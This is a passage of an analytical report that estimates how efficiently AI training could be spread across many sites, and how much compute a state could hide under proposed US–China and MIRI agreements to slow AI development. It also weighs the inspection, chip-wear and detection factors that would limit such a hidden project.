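| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.58 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.23 | $31 million |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.10 | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.05 | $441 million |
| GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.12 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.08 | $3.8 billion |

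In the Llama-scale case, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Distribution losses reduce this to 3.8 × 10^25, and the model-size penalty reduces it further to 1.2 × 10^25. The model would be about as good as one trained at a single site with a twentieth of the compute. The hardware costs about $37 million for every 10^24 FLOP left after both reductions, 30 times as much as in the smallest case.

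For the 10^25 case, Rahman finds that increasing link speed from 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second raises the share left after distribution losses from 0.37 to 0.82 and cuts the hardware cost from $31 million to $13 million. At 100 megabits per second, distributed training costs about three times as much as training on one site.

The last two rows of the table look better than they are because combined efficiency does not count the time chips spend waiting. In those cases several sites share each copy of the model, and the slow links appear to leave the chips waiting for most of the run. The GPT-5 case uses about 46,000 H100s. If they ran at 40% of peak speed for the full 740 days, as Rahman's figures imply for the first five cases, they would perform about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. The efficiency in the table implies only 1.6 × 10^26, or 7% as much. The cost does include waiting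 time, which is why it rises fivefold between Llama 3.1 and GPT-5 while the compute to match rises only 1.7 times. After allowing for both the waiting and the losses counted in combined efficiency, the chips would achieve less than 1% of what they could on a single site.

The costs of the other cases may also be too low, because all but one assume 40% of the 8-bit peak, about twice what DeepSeek achieved with an 8-bit method.

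### How far the extrapolation holds

Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, but the Llama-scale case has 250 billion parameters and more than 600 copies. Covenant-72B, the largest real run, used about 1/200 of the compute in the 10^26 case and about 1/500 of the operations the chips would perform in the Llama-scale case. Rahman acknowledges that the figures become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

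Epoch AI made a simpler extrapolation from the tests by Charles and colleagues. It estimates that training with eight copies instead of one takes about 1.5 times the compute, and assumes that each further eightfold increase multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 again. With 10,000 copies, the project would need six times the compute of a single site. With 625 copies it would need 3.5 times, an efficiency of about 0.28. Rahman's divergence factor for roughly that number of copies is about 0.16, so the two estimates differ by less than a factor of two.

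The detailed results from Charles and colleagues give reasons to doubt both estimates, in opposite directions. Adding copies reduces efficiency faster than Epoch AI's rule implies. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from one copy to two raised the loss by 0.26%, from two to four by a further 0.39%, and from four to eight by 0.82%. Under a constant multiplier, each doubling would add about the same amount. If the increases keep growing, hundreds of copies could be much less efficient than either estimate.

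Larger models, however, lose less when training is split among several copies. The gap between one copy and four shrank from 1.6% at 90 million parameters to 0.65% at 2.4 billion and 0.48% at 10 billion. A model with 250 billion parameters might lose very little with four copies, and perhaps not much with 16. Rahman's formula accounts for this effect, but no experiment has tested the effect with hundreds of copies.

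Rahman's model-size penalty also seems to double-count part of the loss. It depends on all the text that the copies process, which in the Llama-scale case is 26 times the ideal amount. But the distribution losses already discount 85% of that work, so the run is equivalent to a single-site run with about four times the ideal amount (26 × 0.15). In Rahman's tables the penalty is 0.95 at 1.6 times the ideal and 0.63 at seven times, so at four times it would be around 0.75. The combined efficiency would then be about 0.11 instead of 0.05.

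Mild overtraining is also less of a problem than the formula suggests. Developers often train a smaller model on more text because it takes less compute to run. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about twice the ideal amount of text under the 20-token rule.

Data could be a tighter limit. Rahman writes that the largest cases would need tens of trillions of different tokens. By the standard formula, the Llama-scale case would process about 170 trillion tokens and the 10^26 case about 235 trillion. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 was trained on a little over 35 trillion. A project that ran out of text would have to repeat some, and a model learns less from each repetition.

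New methods may reduce the losses. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) found that when each site exchanges its full copy of the model with a few others, quality falls as the number of copies grows. Having each site send smaller messages to more sites limited the loss. The work is recent, and even results with dozens of copies would be far short of the scale needed.

For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B across hundreds of tiny sites, an efficiency between 0.05 and 0.2 seems reasonable. Rahman's 0.05 is at the low end because of the possible double counting. The high end combines Epoch AI's less severe rule for divergence with a smaller penalty for model size.

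Reinforcement learning is easier to spread than the main training run, because sites that generate attempts need an updated model only occasionally.

### A few large, well-linked sites

Training across small sites is the hardest case, but most states with many chips would have some large data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would train in the ordinary way, averaging their gradients at every step, so their copies of the model would stay identical. The only loss would be the time spent exchanging data.

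Epoch AI considers a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the size of the run behind Grok 4. With 1.1 billion tokens per step, the run would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Exchanging gradients between sites would take about 220 milliseconds per step at 6 million gigabits per second. Light would take about 24 milliseconds of that to travel 4,800 km of fibre, and sending the gradients would take most of the rest. If the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would last about 5% longer. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

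Epoch AI's estimate that the exchange adds 5% depends on the amount of text per step, which it extrapolated from smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million tokens per step. If the largest useful amount were a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, each step would take 1.2 seconds and the exchange would add about 18%, unless the builders laid more fibre. Ordinary training also stops at every site when one link fails. The 5% does not include that lost time, which should be counted under uptime.

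A state with a smaller project would need much less network capacity. The 324 gigabits per second that Charles and colleagues calculated for Llama 3.1 405B is less than half the capacity of one channel in the fibre that Epoch AI describes, and each pair of fibres has 64 channels. Distance would hardly matter, because a delay of 24 milliseconds is tiny next to a 26-second training step. CAICT's figure of 20 milliseconds between China's main hubs would also be no obstacle, although it doesn't show how much data the links could carry.

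Companies already train AI models across more than one building. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres using ordinary training methods. NVIDIA tested a similar approach on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a rougher figure. They suppose that splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres costs 30% more than training on one site, which would still be well within a state's budget. The 30%, equivalent to an efficiency of 0.77, is an illustrative assumption. If Epoch AI is right, it is too high for sites with dedicated fibre. It may be too low for DiLoCo over slower links, since Epoch AI's rule of 1.5 times the compute for each eightfold increase in copies gives about 80% extra for 20 copies.

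The middle estimate of China's smuggled chips is 100,000 H100e. Spread over 20 sites, these chips would produce about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with dedicated fibre, 1.5 × 10^26 with a 30% compute overhead, and 1.1 × 10^26 by Epoch AI's rule. Even the lowest figure is more than half of what they would produce at a single site.

| Factor | Training across several sites |
|---|---|
| Stock | Not estimated |
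| Diversion fraction | Not estimated |
| Sustained utilisation | Not estimated |
| Distributed-training efficiency | About 0.95 for 23 large sites on dedicated fibre (modelled); 0.77 for 20 sites (illustration), or 0.56 by Epoch AI's rule; 0.63 in Agora, including waiting time; 0.78 falling to 0.05 for very small sites (modelled), with a reasoned range of 0.05 to 0.2 at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B |

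## A hidden project under a US–China agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China slow AI development together and put off superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Because neither government would take the other's word, the paper estimates how much compute a cheating state could hide. It puts this hidden share, called the diversion fraction, at 0.1% to 1.5% of the world's AI compute. The authors think a project that small would need well over ten years to reach superintelligence.

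### How the plan counts chips

*AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story. In 2029 an American president proposes a deal and China accepts. Both countries declare their chips, send inspectors to each other's data centres and stop training new models, though finished models keep running. Research resumes in 2030 under shared rules. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, when development pauses again, and cautious progress towards superintelligence begins in 2040. *AI 2040* estimates a 3% to 15% chance that a plan like this happens.

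In the scenario described in Hamamoto's guide *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), companies that bought more than 10,000 H100e declare them first. Within a year, the count covers every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100e. Roughly 1% of sales still have no known destination, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or because owners retired old chips. Analysts find half of these chips in data centres visible in satellite images. For the last 0.5%, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

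In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write both scenarios, explains why he and his co-authors expect the count to work. Only a few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in data centres that use the output of entire power plants, and most of the others can be traced through sales records. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan says that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

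### What share could stay hidden

The main estimate comes from a supplement on covert projects, for which Brendan Halstead led the modelling. The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. China could then obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was about 1.5 million H100e, not adjusted for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

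The scenario's story of a hidden Chinese project uses a smaller number. In the discussion of its launch post, the AI Futures Project put the hidden project's compute at about 500,000 H100e, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That world total fits the team's earlier work, in which Dean forecast 100 million for the end of 2027 and growth of 2.25 times a year. It is lower than the 280 million that the 0.001% threshold implies, but at Dean's rate the stock would grow from 200 million to 280 million in about five months.

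The table converts all the estimates using a world total of 200 million H100e. A state can hide only chips it physically has, so the last column gives the share of the chips inside China. This assumes those chips still make up 9% of the world's compute, as they did at the end of 2025, which would be 18 million H100e.

| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100e | Share of chips inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
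| Chips not located, in Alexander's account | 1.5% | 3 million | 17% |
| Upper end of the supplement's range | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 16% |
| Most that either side could hide, in the main scenario | About 1% | 2 million | 11% |
| Median in the supplement | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 8% |
| Hidden project in the story | 0.25% | 500,000 | 3% |
| Lower end of the supplement's range | 0.1% | 200,000 | 1% |

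Alexander's statement that the two sides could locate 98.5% of chips probably comes from the upper end of the supplement's range for the hidden share. The remaining 1.5% is therefore closer to a bad case than to a central estimate, and is double the median.

The last column uses the other cases' definition of the diversion fraction, which makes the hidden share look much larger. To keep 1.4% of the world's compute out of the accounts, China would have to hide about one in six of the chips on its territory. That seems like a lot when its largest data centres are visible from space, which is a reason to treat the upper end as a stretch. If China's share of world compute had grown to 14%, the same number of chips would be one in ten of those on its territory.

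The 0.5% of sales that remain untraced in the story would be about a million chips' worth of compute. This is similar to the supplement's median, but the supplement considers chips that one government deliberately sets aside. Untraced chips belong to many owners in many countries, some no longer work, and a state might control very few of them. Smuggled chips overlap with both groups. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 is already larger than the hidden project in the story, though those chips will be at least four years old by 2029.

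The number of hidden chips also depends on how fast the world's stock grows. Manufacturers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. At Dean's growth rate, the stock would reach about 230 million by the end of 2028. If it kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would reach 540 million, and the same 0.75% would be 4 million chips instead of 1.5 million. The shares are probably more reliable than the counts, but they are uncertain too. The paper reports that members of the team had different intuitions about hidden projects, and it lists the subject among those most in need of further work.

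### What 500,000 hidden chips could do

Five hundred thousand H100e is slightly less than xAI had in its two Memphis data centres at the end of 2025. At the prices Hamamoto gives, $6,000 to $10,000 per H100e, the chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, a small sum for either government. Power is a bigger constraint. Based on Berg and Ho's figures, each H100e uses about 0.7 kilowatts at full power, so the project would need around 340 megawatts.

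All the estimates in the table are numbers of chips. A hidden chip is unlikely to do as much useful work as a declared one, so comparing a hidden project with an open one by chip count would probably overstate the hidden project's useful compute. A hidden project would have fewer engineers to choose from and no support from the manufacturer, and it might use several generations of chip.

Occupancy might be better than usual because a hidden cluster has a single user, but the other factors would probably be worse. The guess of 20% sustained utilisation for a pooled, mixed cluster seems a fair middle value for a hidden project too, with a range of 10% to 35%. For losses between sites, the middle column uses the 0.77 that Scher and Thiergart assumed for 20 data centres, and the outer columns use 0.56 and 0.95 from Epoch AI's work.

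| Step, for 500,000 H100e | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak output in 100 days | 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Sustained utilisation | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Distributed-training efficiency | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Usable compute in 100 days | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Usable compute in a year | 9 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

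In the middle case, the project could repeat the Grok 3 run in about two months if it used all its compute, but it would not put everything into one run. If it devoted 10% to 23% of its compute to final training runs, as the three companies with published figures did, a year's work would produce a model trained with 2.4 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about the scale of a leading 2025 model, though a team in 2030 would get more out of the same compute with better methods.

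A well-run open project that sustains 37% on one site does about 2.4 times as much useful work per chip as the hidden project in the middle column. The hidden project's 0.25% of the world's chips would therefore do only as much training work as about 0.1% of the world's chips would in the open project.

### Wear and discovery

Under the plan, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, so a hidden project can use only the chips it started with. A commenter on the launch post thought that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use. There is no good public data on this, and a lightly used chip may last much longer. But if chips last five years on average and the risk of failure is constant, only one in seven still works after ten years and one in twenty after fifteen. Over fifteen years, the project would get about a third of the computing it would get if no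 chips failed.

Discovery shortens the project in the same way. The same reader estimated that in a world worried enough about AI to have dismantled its chip industry, spies would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering a hidden project. As an illustration, a 70% chance over ten years is about 11% a year. At that rate, the project would have a 16% chance of lasting fifteen years and would run for an average of seven of them. With chip failures included, each chip would do about three years of work on average out of a possible fifteen, a discount of roughly 80%.

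This average combines very different outcomes. A project that inspectors shut down in its third year may have achieved little or none of its aim, while one that survives keeps all of its compute. The chance that a project lasts as long as it needs is therefore a better measure of how dangerous hidden projects are. For a government deciding whether to cheat, the 84% chance of exposure matters more than the average, because exposure could end the treaty or start a war.

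The discount for the risk of discovery should cover only the years after the project has its chips, because the supplement's range already excludes diversions large enough to produce clear evidence at the start. Discounting for that early risk as well would count it twice.

The range describes how much compute China could take without *unambiguous* evidence, so the United States might well have grounds for suspicion at much lower levels. Algorism, a site that promotes standards of conduct for people and AI, argues that somebody under great pressure, with reasons to prefer the comfortable answer, still has to decide whether an anomaly in the accounts is a clerical error or the edge of a hidden project. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no actual decision procedures. If governments act only on proof, the hidden share could approach the top of the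 range. If they inspect whenever they are suspicious, it should be lower, but there would be more false alarms.

### Why the authors expect it to take more than a decade

Without a deal, the authors expect AI to automate programming in early 2030 and reach superintelligence in early 2031. The hidden project in their scenario doesn't surpass top human experts until about 2043 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. One reader asked why it would take more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when the plan requires everyone else to publish their research.

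The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project has very little. Without the deal, about half of the world's 200 million H100e would be used for AI research and development, and the hidden project has one two-hundredth of that research compute. The shortage would slow its experiments and, once AI can do research, limit how many AI researchers it could run.

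If research speed were proportional to compute, the hidden project would take far longer to reach superintelligence than the paper's estimate of about fifteen years. The open race takes about two years, counting from the start of the deal in 2029, so a project with one two-hundredth of the compute would take 400 years. If the comparison is instead with a single company that has a fifth of the world's research compute, the project would take 80 years. The paper's estimate therefore implies that research speeds up much less than in proportion to compute, that the hidden project gets a lot of help from published algorithms, or both.

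The scenario's dates roughly fit a rule in which research speed grows with compute raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.55. The rule isn't published in this form, but it shows how sensitive the estimate is to the number of hidden chips. With the supplement's median of 1.5 million H100e instead of 500,000, the estimate would fall from fifteen years to between eight and ten. If the fifteen-year estimate assumes that hidden chips work as well as declared ones, correcting for their lower output would raise it to between 21 and 24 years. "More than a decade" is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the scenario's project, but not a safe lower limit for every project within the supplement's range.

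The agreement's starting date also matters a great deal, according to the paper. In its scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI can automate programming. If it began after that point, the hidden project would start with AI systems that could already do much of its research, and it would need far less time. If the agreement began earlier than in the scenario, the project would take longer.

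### Algorithms spread, chips do not

The most serious objection to the estimate is that better methods would let the hidden project do more with every chip it has. If published research made each FLOP twice as effective every two years, a FLOP would achieve 32 times as much after ten years. Even if six in seven of the project's chips had failed by then, it would have over four times its original effective capacity.

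One of the three main risks Alexander sees in going too slowly is that training that takes a city-sized data centre today might one day need only a university department's hardware, and then no agreement based on counting chips could work. Other critics think a fundamentally more efficient learning method could arrive suddenly. By a common rough estimate, the human brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second, the speed of one H100, so 500,000 H100s already match half a million brains on paper. If the obstacle is software, any of the hidden stocks in the table would be more than enough.

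The proposal accepts that algorithms spread to hidden projects and chips don't. It therefore favours permitted progress from larger training runs over progress from better methods, since a rival can copy a published method but not a data centre. It also predicts that compulsory publication would make research on algorithms less profitable. This argument is weak on its own. According to one reader's account, Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators rather than transparency.

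It is doubtful that regulators could slow algorithmic progress much. One critic in the launch discussion imagined a small national agency reviewing hundreds of complaints while companies quietly copied each other's improvements, and guessed that regulation would slow progress by at most a factor of two. The critic was more confident that governments could control factories and chips. This seems right on present evidence, because states have long experience controlling physical goods but hardly any restricting the spread of ideas.

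### When everyone else stops

The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative, Plan S, in which the world stops advancing AI indefinitely. A hidden stock of chips would be more dangerous under that plan. The AI Futures Project wrote that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage in Plan A, but might gain one in a world that had shut down its chip industry. In its example, the covert project has improved its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold by 2040 and is a few years from automating AI research, while the rest of the world is still negotiating how to restart.

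A hidden project's relative strength depends on what it is competing with. In Plan A, the world's stock reaches 60 billion H100e in 2034, and 500,000 chips would be about one part in 120,000 of it. Rodriguez and Cox report the authors' view that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. If every country stopped building chips instead, the hidden chips would stay near their original 0.25% of the world's stock, and the project would have the only AI still advancing.

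Defenders of a full shutdown reply that governments willing to destroy their own chip factories would also be willing to attack a hidden data centre, so neither power would take the risk. They add that a superintelligence would need robots, factories and weapons to turn its abilities into power, and that these would be easy to notice in a world without advanced computing. This reply is plausible if a project needs a visible industry, but weaker if an AI could do serious damage with computers alone. It also depends on leaders staying as alarmed as they were at the start.

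Growth in open compute is also dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan builds up chips and software that could set off a very fast intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI improves AI. By the 2030s, many companies and countries would have enough to start one. Forethought thinks a single project that did so in secret could have superintelligence within a week, and the fear that a rival might do this gives each side a reason to go first.

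The numbers support part of Forethought's case. One per cent of 60 billion H100e is 600 million, three times the world's entire stock in 2029 and 1,200 times the hidden project in the story. At that scale, a state would gain much more from misusing a small part of its declared chips than from all its hidden chips. The plan relies on mutual deterrence. Each power would build its new data centres in countries where the other could seize or destroy them, so a power that broke the agreement would lose its compute. This protects better against an open breach than against one that takes a week and goes unnoticed.

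### Finding the project later

Inspectors have their best chance of finding a hidden project at the beginning, when they can compare sales records with the chips actually installed. A project that gets past this initial accounting creates no new discrepancies in the records. Attention may also fade, and records of chips that were new in 2029 will be of little use in 2040.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 better technology, including lie detectors and methods of auditing AI without exposing private data, would make both sides very confident that no hidden project existed. It notes that its scenario assumes nobody detects the project after it starts. Even without new technology, it thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of that size, though it is less sure of this. The fifteen-year path is therefore a deliberately pessimistic case.

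It is hard to know how much to rely on lie detectors that don't yet exist, especially since the state employing the people being tested could refuse the test. Satellite images, defectors and spies, by contrast, have a long track record. A 340-megawatt project with hundreds of staff would have to escape detection by all of them every year it runs.

The treaty may not last that long. Alexander notes that the START agreements on nuclear weapons held for decades before they collapsed, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the US–China treaty failed after five years, a hidden project would have done only part of its work. Both governments could then go back to racing with their declared chips. In Plan A, those chips would have multiplied by then, so the hidden ones would add almost nothing.

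### The MIRI agreement

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, proposed much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their proposal also relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

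Plan A's threshold for declaring chips is 2,800 H100e, 175 times MIRI's threshold of 16. At 40% of peak speed for 100 days, 2,800 H100e would perform about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Sixteen would perform 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and would need five years to reach the training compute that MIRI's plan bans. A holder just below Plan A's threshold could therefore train a substantial model alone, while one below MIRI's could not get near the banned level without pooling chips with others.

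Sites this small can be combined for one training run. In Rahman's model, a run of 10^24 FLOP across such sites loses only about a fifth of its compute, but a run of 10^25 FLOP loses more than three-quarters. The low threshold for clusters therefore does little to prevent small violations of the FLOP limit, but it makes large ones very wasteful.

At the middle estimate, a state with 500,000 hidden H100e would reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than four hours. The limit alone is therefore worthless against a large hidden stock, and the agreement depends almost entirely on tracking the chips. Its drafters believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI or in training methods could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

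MIRI's proposed ban on research addresses the objection about algorithms more directly than Plan A does, because a hidden project would have to make its own discoveries with a small team. But governments would have to detect banned research as well as banned hardware. The ban would also slow research elsewhere, so a hidden project that did make progress would face fewer capable AI systems on the other side.

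### How a treaty's design changes the estimate

Several of the factors depend on choices that negotiators can make, and the choices sometimes pull in opposite directions.

| Choice in the treaty | Main factor it changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter notice before the count begins | Diversion fraction | Lowers it, since a state has less time to set chips aside |
| Lower threshold for declaring chips | Diversion fraction and distributed-training efficiency | Lowers both, but inspectors have many more sites to check |
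| Cash and amnesty for undeclared chips | Diversion fraction | Lowers it for private holders, and hardly changes it for a state |
| Joint control of new chips | Sustained utilisation and stock | Lowers both over time, as failed chips go unreplaced |
| Inspections on suspicion, without proof | Length of the project | Shortens it, with more false alarms |
| Continued growth of declared compute | Hidden share of the world's stock | Lowers it, but raises the danger from misuse of declared chips |
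| Compulsory publication of research | Value of each FLOP | Raises it for hidden and open projects alike |
| Ban on research | Value of each FLOP | Keeps it lower, if governments can enforce the ban |

Advance notice of a deal may be the easiest of these factors to address. The supplement's range depends on diversion starting a year before the deal, and public negotiations could well last that long. A government that expected the talks to succeed would have time to prepare, so an early chip count, agreed before the rest of the treaty, would help more than a stricter count at the end.

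The estimates for utilisation and for losses between sites in the ledger are the middle values from the calculation for 500,000 chips.

| Factor | Hidden project under Plan A |
|---|---|
| Stock | About 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, assumed in the scenario; about 18 million inside China if its share stays at 9% |
| Diversion fraction | 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute (80% interval), or about 1% to 16% of the chips inside China; 0.25% and 3% for the project in the story |
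| Sustained utilisation | Not estimated; reasoned guess of 20%, with a range of 10% to 35%, before chips wear out |
| Distributed-training efficiency | Not estimated; 0.77 assumed, with a range of 0.56 to 0.95 |
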